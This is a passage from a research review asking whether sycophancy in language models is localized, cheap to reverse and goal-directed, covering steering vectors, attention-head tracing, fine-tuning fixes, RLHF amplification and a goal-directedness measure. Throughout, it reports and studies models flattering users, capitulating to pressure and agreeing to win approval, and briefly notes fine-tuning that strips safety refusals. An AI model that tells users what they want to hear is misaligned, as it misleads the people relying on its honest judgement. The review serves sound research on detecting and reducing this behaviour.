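Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. To find where the model carried a fact, they used causal tracing, which garbles the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in" so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations at a few layers. If the right answer comes back, those activations carried information about it. They then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one MLP so that the model would assert something false, and measured how well the edit worked at different layers.

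How well edits worked was almost unrelated to where the tracing found the fact, though one would expect them to work best there. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the method's default, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative.

Hase and colleagues suggest that layers accumulate information gradually, so an edit to one layer can override what others have contributed. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In their view, tracing and editing answer different questions, so a successful edit does not confirm that tracing found where the fact is stored.

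Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the argument to attention heads in an experiment that closely resembles the one on sycophancy. Earlier work had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 heads and steered them to make the model more truthful. With the usual steering vectors, the chosen heads worked far better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, which amounts to adding a vector whose strength depends on the input. With these edits, the chosen heads and random heads both did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads.

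They then edited 24 heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone matched the full fine-tuning, though none of the five had given high probe accuracy. This supports the suspicion that editing a location can change a behaviour even where a probe isn't very accurate, at least if the edit is optimized.

The sycophancy experiment used random directions in the selected heads as a control. It didn't test the best available edits in random heads, so the advantage of the selected heads might come from how the researchers built the vectors. Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness, so their result doesn't show that this happened with sycophancy.

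Later work on facts gives localization more support. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that methods which trace effects on the output are a poor guide to editing. But when they identified the MLPs that look up a fact and edited only those, not the parts that later extract it and put it into words, the edits survived rephrased questions and attempts to retrain the old fact. Editing the lookup stage may help because a fact left intact there could still reach the output by another route.

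Nobody knows in advance where an ordinary model stores a fact, which makes all these methods hard to check. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training models so that learning personal details about invented people could change only certain weights. Existing methods for removing information mostly missed those weights, even when the model stopped giving out the details. A simple method that was given the correct location removed the details thoroughly and made them hard to recover. Knowing the correct location can therefore be very useful, but suppressing an output does not show that a method has found it.

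Editing selected parts of a network has had mixed results in practice. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that none of the four methods it tested for choosing which weights or features to edit beat untargeted edits. In one case, deleting the chosen parts reduced accuracy on the target facts from 0.90 to about 0.68 before it began to damage the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts about films.

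These experiments are mostly on stored facts. Sycophancy is more like a way of using information already in the prompt, and might be easier or harder to locate than a stored fact.

### A lever need not be the cause

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) directly tested whether a steering vector acts through the process that makes an unsteered model sycophantic. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a persona vector at layer 20, and pairs of instructions telling the model to be sycophantic or not.

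Steering against the vector lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. Almost all of this effect came through 2,998 connections between components in the later layers, about 4% of the candidates. When the researchers let the steering act only through those connections, the score was 39.4. When they blocked those connections, the score went back up to 80.0. From these results alone, someone might conclude that the researchers had found the sycophancy circuit.

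They then measured how much the direction matters when the *instruction* makes the model sycophantic. They ran the model under both instructions and copied some or all of its layer-20 activations from the non-sycophantic run into the sycophantic one. Copying only the component along the persona vector removed 29.7% of the instruction's effect on how strongly the model preferred sycophantic answers. Copying everything except that component removed 48.5%, and copying the whole state removed 80.8%. The first two figures need not add up to the third. So the direction is part of the cause, but most of the effect depends on other things.

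The process leading to the vector is also much less compact than the pathway out of it. The researchers looked for connections from the input to layer 20 that could reproduce the model's position along the vector. The largest set they tried, with 14,656 connections, reproduced 77% of the difference. To keep the replies nearly as sycophantic as the intact model's, they needed a circuit of about 100,000 connections from instruction to output.

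Refusal, the habit of declining harmful requests, looks very different in the same model. 699 connections reproduced 99% of the difference along the refusal direction. When the researchers disabled the connections that build up this direction and restored only the model's position along it, they recovered 94% of the lost tendency to refuse. The comparison with sycophancy isn't perfectly matched, because in some tests they removed the refusal direction itself, whereas for sycophancy they changed the instruction. But it suggests that "having a direction" can mean quite different things for different behaviours.

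The experiment used only one model, and an instruction to be sycophantic may work differently from the ordinary tendency to agree with a user. Even so, it distinguishes two things that a steering result alone does not, because the steering vector's effect passed through few components while the behaviour itself drew on many.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found a similar gap between sufficiency and necessity in Gemma 2. They prompted the model to take on a warm, ingratiating or conflict-avoiding character in 948 situations involving social pressure. For each character, they found the eight directions that best captured how the activations differed from those of a neutral version. Adding these directions to the neutral model recovered 98% of the change in behaviour for the ingratiating character and 86% for the warm one, but only 40% for the conflict-avoiding one.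 Removing them from the sycophantic runs had less than 7% of the effect of wiping out the whole layer, after subtracting the effect of random directions.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents the behaviour redundantly, so other parts of the activations can take over. That may be right, but the removal test was fairly weak. They removed the directions at only one layer and only at the last token, so later layers could have recovered the information from elsewhere. Wiping out a layer is also such a drastic change that even 7% of its effect might be noticeable.

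### Sycophancy or agreement in general?

A direction could be sufficient and necessary for sycophantic agreement without being specific to it. Most steering experiments would not detect this, because they measure only whether the model stops endorsing the user's opinion. Buchan designed a test to detect it.

For each of 25 topics, he wrote two contradictory statements, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats", and presented each as the user's opinion in a separate conversation. The prompt told the model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to act as a friend having a casual conversation and say whether it agreed. If the model agreed with each statement more than 60% of the time, he classed the topic as sycophantic. Agreement with both sides is better evidence of sycophancy than agreement with one, which might just reflect the model's settled preference. The model agreed 90% of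 the time that books are better than films, but it usually disagreed with the reverse, so it wasn't just echoing the user.

The model was sycophantic on seven topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee. On well-established facts, it mostly endorsed the true statement and almost never the false one, so these facts serve as a comparison. A vector that targets sycophancy should stop the model from agreeing with both sides about cats and dogs, without stopping it from agreeing that the Earth is round.

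Buchan computed the mean difference between activations before disagreement and before agreement, and steered the model by adding this difference at layer 8. Before steering, the model agreed with 93% of the sycophantic statements and 96% of a comparable set of true ones. Steering cut agreement by 89% on the sycophantic statements, by 14% on the comparable true ones, and by 20% across all the true statements.

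He therefore concludes that the vector captures agreement in general, although some kinds of agreement are much more sensitive to it. The difference between 89% and 14% is arguably selective enough to be useful, and a random direction, tested on some of the items, produced a gap of only 7 percentage points. But making a product even somewhat less willing to confirm that vaccines do not cause autism creates a new problem.

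The selectivity may also reflect the topics more than the vector. Buchan argues that a uniform push towards disagreement can't explain the gap, because the model agreed about equally often in both cases before steering. But agreement rates close to 100% can hide large differences in log-odds. If the model says yes to one statement with probability 0.95 and to another with probability 0.9999, subtracting 5 from the log-odds of each lowers the first to about 0.11 but the second only to about 0.98. With 20 replies per statement, as in his main test, the two would look much the same before steering. Buchan acknowledges that his measure of sycophancy might really measure how shallow the agreement is.

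That measure is the lower of the model's two agreement rates on a topic, and it predicted the effect of steering well. The correlation was 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. One exception was a topic about the ethics of zoos. The model agreed with both sides most of the time, but steering reduced its agreement by only 24%, compared with a predicted 72%.

Buchan also checked whether the model's activations distinguish sycophantic agreement from factual agreement. For each kind, he found the subspace spanned by the main directions along which the activations varied. The two subspaces were much less alike (a similarity of 0.15, where 1 means identical) than subspaces he got by splitting the same activations at random (0.32). The steering vector, however, projected almost equally onto both (the ratio was between 0.90 and 0.97), so it did not target sycophantic agreement specifically.

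This is his main evidence that the distinction is readable but not writable. It is suggestive, but the two groups also differ in topic. One is largely about pets, drinks and seasons and the other is about science and history, while a random split mixes these topics. Some of the difference between the subspaces may therefore reflect topic. He also computed the vector from all agreement against all disagreement, so it was not designed to separate one kind of agreement from the other. Buchan suggests that steering individual heads might work better.

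The effect depends heavily on how the prompt frames the conversation. Without steering, the model agreed with 93% of the sycophantic statements under the casual-friend prompt, 5% under a neutral prompt, and 2% under a prompt that asked for an expert's honest assessment. The vector's side effects also varied with the prompt. At half the main strength, it reduced agreement with true statements by 3% under the casual prompt, but from 100% to 70% under the neutral one. A developer who tested the vector only under the casual prompt, where sycophancy was common, would have missed most of this damage.

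The method of testing both sides also identified similar topics as sycophantic in Mistral-7B-Instruct. But steering reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, which was too little to test specificity meaningfully.

### A few attention heads

The best evidence that sycophancy is confined to a few components comes from Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They gave three models multiple-choice science questions, both with and without a user's statement that a particular wrong answer was right. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly without the statement and wrongly with it.

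To find out which components were responsible, the researchers copied activations from the run without an opinion into the run with one and checked whether this restored the correct answer. This test alone would pick up any component that helps to output an answer. So they added a third version of each question, which changed the correct letter by swapping the letters of two answers, without stating an opinion. A component that matters only when there is an opinion probably carries information about that opinion.

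In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to affect the final token around layer 12, but the model did not retrieve an answer until layer 17. A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion. When Chen, Ying and colleagues disabled these heads, most of the sycophancy disappeared and accuracy on questions without an opinion barely fell. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the model had to write out its answer, so the heads were not just tracking the letters A to D.

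Unlike most steering experiments, this one tests necessity and sparsity together, and the results for Llama support both. The mechanism is less concentrated in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where the opinion is spread over more heads.

It is less clear that the heads are specific to sycophancy. They seem to carry information about what the user believes, which a model needs to follow a good hint as well as a bad one. Accuracy on questions where the user gives no opinion doesn't show whether the model would still listen to a user who is right. Testing the heads the way Buchan tested his vector would help settle this.

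Deferring to a claim in the prompt and giving in to doubt alone can depend on different heads in the same model. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", without proposing an answer, a different set of heads from those described above suppressed the model's original answer and promoted another.

In larger models, whether sycophancy appears to depend on particular heads may vary with how researchers disable them. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, identified 57 heads in Llama-3.1-70B, about 1% of its heads, that seem to be involved in both sycophancy and lying. Replacing their outputs with average values affected sycophancy no more than doing the same to random heads, but projecting out a direction and copying activations between runs both had detectable effects. Pandey suggests that redundant pathways compensate when so few heads are missing. If so, heads can take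 part in a behaviour without being necessary for it.

The components behind a behaviour may also change when developers retrain the model. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which components mattered for various tasks as they fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The set of important attention components changed considerably, while the important MLPs were more stable. On arithmetic, training only the 800 components that had mattered at the start worked better than training everything, but no better than training 800 random ones. They did not study sycophancy. But since the most precisely located mechanism for sycophancy consists of attention heads, knowing which heads are involved may be more useful for intervening on a finished model than for deciding which weights to retrain.

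## Superficial as cheap to reverse

How much effort it takes to reverse a behaviour depends on what counts as reversing it. A developer might want to suppress sycophancy while the model runs, train it out of the weights, or keep it out when someone trains the model further. Any one of these can be easy while the others are hard. Run-time steering tests only how easy sycophancy is to suppress, since the weights stay the same and the sycophancy returns when the developer removes the steering vector.

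The line between suppression and training is a little blurred. Adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to adding a constant (a bias) to that layer, so an engineer could save the vector as part of the model's weights. But the rest of the network would be unchanged, so the earlier layers would still pick up the user's opinion, and the constant would only counteract some of its effects. Training can do more because it can make the change depend on the input. For example, a trained model could in principle stop agreeing with users who are wrong while still agreeing with those who are right.

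Keeping sycophancy out of a model is a separate problem from removing it, because developers usually keep updating their models, and users of open models fine-tune them for their own purposes. A fix that lasts only until the next round of training is still useful, but someone has to repeat it after each round.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Most of the argument about how little training it takes to change a model's behaviour concerns assistants in general. It goes back to *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompts and replies, with no preference optimization or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves. Crowd workers then compared the model's replies to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They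 judged its reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%.

Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for what they named the superficial alignment hypothesis. In their version, a model already has its knowledge after pretraining, and post-training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

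Only 13 of the experiment's 1,000 examples showed the model how to handle a harmful request, yet it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. It was more likely to fail when the prompt only implied the harmful intent. Similarly, training on a few examples of non-sycophantic answers may stop blatant flattery but not the kind that works through framing and omission.

The argument from few parameters relies on common fine-tuning methods such as LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, often less than 1% as many. Supporters of the inference-control argument have shown that a carefully written prompt can get a pretrained model to follow instructions.

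### Style comes quickly, reasoning does not

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that human preferences are a poor measure of some abilities. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school maths problems. On new problems from GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, the first copy got 14.7% right and the maths-trained copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the two models' replies, it chose the first copy's in 84.4% of cases and the maths-trained copy's in 0.24%, apparently because the first copy's chatty style outweighed its wrong answers.

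They also fine-tuned several pretrained models on growing amounts of data, from 100 examples up to as many as 10,000, for maths, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, for instance, doubling the score would take 16 times as much data. When they sorted the mistakes on the maths and multi-step questions, they found that 100 examples were enough to fix most of the formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added more. They concluded that the hypothesis is an over-simplification at best.

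In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from a change to its output layer, which turns the final activations into scores for the possible next tokens. They froze the rest of a pretrained Llama 2 model and trained this layer to imitate the token probabilities of the chat model made from it. The table gives their results for the 7B model.

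| Llama-2-7B | Maths accuracy (higher is better) | Toxicity (lower is better) | Harmful replies (lower is better) | TruthfulQA (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.037 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Pretrained with new output layer | 0.140 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Chat model | 0.230 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The new layer eliminated toxic and harmful replies on these tests, but it recovered only about half of the improvement in maths. In one problem about the price of some pastries, the modified model set out the steps neatly but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model correctly got 694. On TruthfulQA, the new layer recovered nearly all the improvement in the 7B model but only two thirds of it in the 13B model.

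Neither group tested sycophancy, and some forms of it could take more training to reverse than others. A model might stop opening with compliments after 100 examples, since that is a change of style. It might still need much more training to give good criticism, because noticing that a user's argument is wrong takes some reasoning.

### Measuring cheapness in bits

These arguments use different units (examples, parameters and prompts), which makes them hard to compare. Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed converting all of them into the length of a computer program. The complexity of a task T at a score of δ, given a model with weights θ, is

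C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

A task consists of a set of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring the answers. P_θ is a program P that can use the model's weights, which don't count towards its length. C(T_δ | θ) is therefore the length, in bits, of the shortest such program that scores at least δ on the task.

Suppose the task is grade-school maths and δ is 90%. Without a language model, the program would need code for understanding English and planning the calculation, so it would presumably be very long. With a good enough model, it might only have to load the weights and supply a suitable prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that many tasks need a long program without the pretrained model but only a short one with it. They don't set a threshold for "short" because they see no principled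 way to choose one.

In this framework, a short program can contain a small set of compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them, or it can contain a small set of added weights or a compressed prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried all three on maths, translation and instruction following. Prompts generally scored best among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones, and added weights among the longest.

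Some of the programs were tiny. The three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems unaided, and a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Much of this program was probably overhead, because its length includes the Python script, though not the software libraries the script calls. The script for the prompt-based methods is 3,704 bits long, so if one of those methods produced the program, only the remaining 654 bits (about 82 bytes) related to maths.

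This lets them answer Raghavendra and colleagues, who took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible score. Because the definition includes a target score, a short program can be enough to do a task fairly well even if doing it very well takes a much longer one. A program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of a single image from a standard collection, brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4%. Much longer programs barely improved on that, so a perfect score may need far more information.

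They reply to Chen, Perin and colleagues that changing the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model. When they tried it, it gave neither short programs nor high scores, which is not surprising, since the output layer of Llama-2-7B alone has about 131 million weights. They also see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only when a linear layer can extract it. This seems right methodologically, although Chen, Perin and colleagues do show that some effects of post-training need no change to the layers where the model does most of its reasoning.

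### An eight-kilobyte vector

A steering vector is also a short program, or most of one. In a model such as Llama-2-7B, whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers, storing the vector at 16 bits per number takes

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits = 8 kilobytes

plus a short script to load the model and add the vector. That is tiny beside the model, whose weights take up about 13 gigabytes, and it is tempting to conclude that sycophancy must be a trivial thing if 8 kilobytes can suppress it.

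But the vector is 15 times as long as the program that raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% in maths. If a shorter program meant a more trivial behaviour, solving word problems would be more trivial than sycophancy. The maths result shows that the pretrained model already contained most of what it needed to solve the problems. Similarly, a short program that makes an assistant candid shows that the assistant already had most of what candour requires, but it is weak evidence about how elaborate the sycophancy was. To measure that, one would look for the shortest program that makes a *pretrained* model as sycophantic as the assistant.

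Both figures are also only upper bounds. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so finding a working program proves only that the shortest is no longer than the one found. The steering vector is probably far from the shortest. Storing only the sign of each number would take 4,096 bits, if the cruder vector still worked. A prompt could be shorter still. Buchan nearly eliminated sycophancy by asking for an expert's honest assessment instead of a casual chat, and a sentence of 100 characters takes 800 bits at most.

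The answer also depends heavily on how one scores the task. If the aim is only to disagree with users who are wrong, a program that prints "I disagree" gets full marks without using the model, so the scoring rule must also reward agreement with users who are right. Under that rule, a vector like Buchan's, which also made the model less willing to endorse true statements, might not meet a demanding δ at any strength. Its 8 kilobytes would then be the size of a solution to a different, easier task.

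### Training it out

Training some forms of sycophancy out of a model's weights took very little computing even in 2023. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) wanted to teach Google's Flan-PaLM models that a claim's truth does not depend on who believes it. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added to each claim an invented professor who agreed or disagreed at random, and trained the models to give the right answer regardless of the professor's opinion.

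They first removed any claim that the model got wrong when no opinion was attached. Training on those claims could not teach the model to favour the truth over the professor's opinion, and might just teach it to answer at random. The 62-billion-parameter model became almost perfect at rejecting absurd sums that the user endorsed, but it behaved erratically when they skipped this step.

The extra training took 1,000 steps, compared with up to 60,000 for the models' original instruction tuning. It took about 20 minutes on 64 of Google's TPU chips for the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, and six hours on 512 chips for the largest, which has 540 billion. On questions of opinion, the models became modestly less likely to repeat the user's view, by between 4.7% and 10.0%. On the sums, all but the smallest model became close to perfect, while the smallest started agreeing with every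 false sum.

The results on sums are less impressive than they look, because a model that had learnt to reject every sum would have scored just as well. Wei and colleagues tested only incorrect sums, since the models could not reliably recognize correct ones even without a user's opinion.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, tried to reduce side effects by changing fewer weights. They studied capitulation, where a model backs down after the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" To find the attention heads involved, they copied activations from a version of the conversation in which the user thinks the answer is right, and looked for heads whose copied activations made an apology less likely. Their method, pinpoint tuning, trains only those heads, using conversations in which the model keeps its right answers and corrects its wrong ones.

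| Llama-2-13B | Right answers kept after a challenge | Maths accuracy (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.9% | 33.9% |
| All weights trained | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| 64 selected heads trained | 86.7% | 35.5% |
| LoRA | 79.7% | 37.9% |

Pinpoint tuning greatly reduced capitulation and left the model's maths ability intact, whereas training all the weights damaged that ability. But LoRA, which doesn't require finding the right attention heads, did nearly as well, and training 64 heads chosen at random still raised the share of correct answers the model kept to 74% on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from the training data rather than from locating the behaviour.

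The selected heads contain 168 million weights, which at 16 bits each would take 336 megabytes to store, about 41,000 times as much as the steering vector. The number of weights that change is only a very loose upper bound on the information needed to reverse capitulation, because a program could instead store the training examples and repeat the fine-tuning. The ratio therefore doesn't show that capitulation is 41,000 times as deep as steering suggests.

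The fix also barely reduced the model's deference to claims in the prompt. On survey questions where users state their opinions first, the model matched those opinions 83.5% of the time before the fix and 81.3% after. The effort that removes one form of sycophancy is therefore not enough to remove every form.

### Better methods, mixed results

More recent methods need less outside data. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) take the training targets from the model itself. They ask it a question without a hint of the user's opinion and record the reply. They then add a hint in favour of a wrong answer and train the model to give the same reply. A second version trains the model to have the same activations on the shared part of the prompt with or without the hint.

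Both versions reduced sycophancy in four Gemma models and in Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on replies did so without lowering MMLU scores, and slightly raised them in two of the larger Gemma models. The method depends on the model already answering well when nobody nudges it, so its success is good evidence that these models had the candid answer available, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

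One of these experiments directly compares suppressing sycophancy with training it away. Gemma 2 2B initially avoided sycophancy 49% of the time. When Irpan and colleagues replaced its activations on the prompt, at every layer, with those from the version without the hint, the figure rose to 86%. Training the weights to produce similar activations unaided raised it to only 64%. Suppression was therefore much more effective than training in this model, but it had an unfair advantage because it relied on someone supplying a copy of the question without the hint, which isn't practical for ordinary conversations.

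Training on replies also reduced sycophancy without undoing the hint's effect on the activations. In Gemma 3 4B, the activations with and without the hint moved further apart during this training. A model can apparently learn to give the uninfluenced answer while its internal response to the user's opinion grows. Someone who looked only at the replies might wrongly conclude that training had removed the opinion's effect inside the model.

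Changing a small number of neurons has had more uneven results. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a sycophancy probe to select about 3% of the MLP neurons in two Gemma 2 models, and fine-tuned only those. In the 2B model, agreement with users' opinions fell from about 91% to 50% on questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics. Their claim that the method matches or beats the best alternatives on all of these tests is hard to reconcile with that rise, since fine-tuning on data like Wei and colleagues' left agreement on politics at 49%.

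Reinforcement learning can also reduce sycophancy, as Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) report in *Pressure, What Pressure?*. The five parts of their reward cover resisting pressure, staying faithful to the context, keeping a consistent position, avoiding agreement for its own sake and getting the facts right. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained. It also fell by up to 17 percentage points on a test where the user suggests an answer in advance, a form of pressure not included in the training.

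### Stubbornness is cheap too

A model that never changes its answer doesn't capitulate to users, but it also can't correct its mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, therefore tested how models respond to both pressure and evidence. When the model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with relevant evidence. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and correct it in the second.

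They used direct preference optimization to train four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to resist pressure, to respond to evidence, or to do both. The table shows the changes in Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of questions, in percentage points. Each cell gives first the change in capitulation, where a decrease is better, and then the change in how often evidence led the model to the right answer, where an increase is better.

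| Trained to | Common misconceptions | Obscure facts | Checking claims | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −26.6 / +0.1 | −41.9 / +9.6 | −32.9 / −53.7 | −25.9 / −18.3 |
| Respond to evidence | +20.7 / +7.8 | −26.4 / +11.5 | +4.2 / −12.5 | +11.7 / +15.0 |
| Do both | −20.8 / +11.9 | −46.9 / +13.5 | −26.4 / +0.9 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

Training only against pressure reduced capitulation everywhere, but on the claim-checking questions it also made the model far worse at using evidence. This would have counted as a success on an ordinary sycophancy test. Training on both kinds of conversation worked much better, though it still increased capitulation on algebra.

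The same recipe did not work on every model. Qwen3-8B was already fairly resistant, capitulating in 17% of cases on average, and training it against pressure made it capitulate more on all four sets. Ma and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and steering, and found similar trade-offs. They suggest that the two behaviours use many of the same heads and neurons. If so, a low-effort intervention on those components will tend to affect both.

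### Is it as cheap to turn off as to turn on?

Tang and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on data designed to instil sycophancy makes it sycophantic very easily. Training can also have this effect by accident. In about half of the combinations of model and question set that Ma and colleagues tested, training a model to respond to evidence made it capitulate more, even when the user offered no evidence.

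Turning sycophancy off is likely to be harder than turning it on. "Agree with the user" and "disagree with the user" are both short rules that a model can follow without knowing anything about the subject. But people want the model to agree when the user is right, which requires judging whether the user is right. No short program can supply this judgement for every subject, so the model must already have it.

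Wei and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Their method worked for models that could distinguish true claims from false ones and failed for the smallest, which often did no better than chance. This suggests that sycophancy is easy to remove on questions the model can answer correctly and may be hard to remove on others. Frontier models can answer many more questions correctly than these could, so sycophancy is presumably easy to remove on a much wider range of questions, but users also ask them harder ones.

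Steering sometimes shows the opposite asymmetry. Panickssery and colleagues found sycophancy easier to reduce than to increase on multiple-choice questions, and Kelkar and colleagues found the same in Gemma. But their measures counted any move away from the user's opinion as a reduction in sycophancy. The experiments therefore tested only whether steering could make a model disagree more, which is easier than making it disagree only when it should.

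### Keeping it out

A fix that takes little training may also be easy to undo. Wei and colleagues saw a hint of this when they trained for longer than necessary. On questions of opinion, sycophancy fell for the first 1,000 steps and then slowly began to rise again, even though they were still training on the data meant to remove it. They therefore recommend stopping after 500 to 1,000 steps.

Later preference training is a more obvious threat. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) presents a proof that optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among those the reward model scores highly. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 possible replies to a question are sycophantic, but 6 of the 10 highest-scoring replies are. Training the model to favour those 10 would raise the share of sycophantic replies from 30% towards 60%. If an earlier fix had cut the share to 1%,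 there would be fewer sycophantic replies to reinforce at first, but the same bias would still increase their share. A developer who wants the fix to last therefore has to correct the reward as well as the model.

Chen, Perin and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as 10 examples compromised a safety-trained model's refusal of harmful requests. When they attached their modified output layer to a model damaged this way, they recovered 88% of the lost effect without lowering its MMLU accuracy. If sycophancy works similarly, a fix might not survive much further training, but developers could reapply it with little effort after each round. They would have to remember to do so, and to check that it still worked.

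## Superficial as not goal-directed

Neither steering nor retraining shows why a model was agreeing with people. Someone who calls sycophancy superficial may mean that the model agrees because it has learnt to talk that way, and isn't trying to achieve anything by it. The opposite view is that the model agrees because it expects approval or a high score to follow. To test either view, researchers need a definition of "trying to achieve something" that applies to a neural network.

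### Defining a goal

The most permissive definition comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argues in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it does. For example, assuming that a chess program wants to win helps people play against it, even if they know nothing about its code. By this standard, a sycophantic model wants approval if "it wants approval" predicts its replies better than simpler descriptions do.

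The usual objection is that this view attributes beliefs and desires to too many things. Dennett accepted that even a thermostat has them in a minimal way. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list. One could predict its replies from beliefs and desires as easily as a person's, although it would not be working anything out.

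*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. It uses a causal graph that contains a decision, its outcome and the mechanisms behind each, such as the rule that links agreement to approval. If changing that rule changes how the system decides, the system is an agent. A rock rolling downhill is not an agent, because it would roll the same way whatever the result.

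The difficulty is deciding whether the training process counts as part of the system. If annotators start to prefer contradiction and a developer retrains a model on their new ratings, the model will learn to contradict people, so the model and its training process together adapt. Without retraining, the finished model might go on agreeing. Since the question is about the finished model, a fair test has to tell it about the new preference without rewarding or punishing any of its replies.

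In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues turn the idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The imagined goal-seeker may make mistakes. In the simplest case, a single choice, it picks action a with probability

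π_β(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

where U(a) is the action's utility and β sets how much utility matters. At β = 0 the choice is random, and a large β means that the best action nearly always wins. The method looks for the β that best predicts the real choices, and the score is the improvement over random guessing.

For example, suppose a model agrees with users 90% of the time, contradicts them otherwise, and gets approval whenever it agrees. The best β gives agreement a probability of 0.9, and the score is

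0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.53 bits

out of a possible 1. But a model that agrees 90% of the time out of sheer habit also scores 0.53, because in this environment the habit and the goal lead to the same choices. Now suppose that half the users approve of contradiction, and that the model can tell which ones. The habitual model still agrees with everyone 90% of the time, so it wins approval only half the time and its score falls to zero. An approval-seeker would switch to contradicting those users and keep its 0.53 bits.

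The range of situations in which MEG is computed therefore limits how informative it is. The result also depends on which goals one considers, because any consistent behaviour maximizes something, and a model that always agrees, for example, perfectly maximizes its own agreement.

To tell whether sycophancy is goal-directed, we can ask whether the model would still agree if it came to believe that agreeing brought disapproval. "Belief" here means only information the model has picked up that can affect what it does.

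### Two models that agree

Two assistants could give identical replies for different reasons. One agrees whenever a user states an opinion. The other predicts how likely the user is to approve of each possible reply and picks the one with the highest chance of approval. Almost all its users prefer agreement, so it agrees too.

Suppose that in both networks these processes end in a score for agreeing, and the model agrees if the score is above zero. In the habitual model, the score is +1 whenever the user states an opinion. In the approval-seeker, the score is the predicted probability of approval if the model agrees minus the predicted probability if it contradicts the user, say 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A researcher finds a vector that lowers the score by 1.5 in either network. Separately, each model learns that its user admires people who contradict them, which swaps the approval-seeker's two predictions.

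| | Agrees out of habit | Agrees to win approval |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +1.0: agrees | +0.6: agrees |
| Vector subtracted | −0.5: contradicts | −0.9: contradicts |
| New belief, no vector | +1.0: agrees | −0.6: contradicts |

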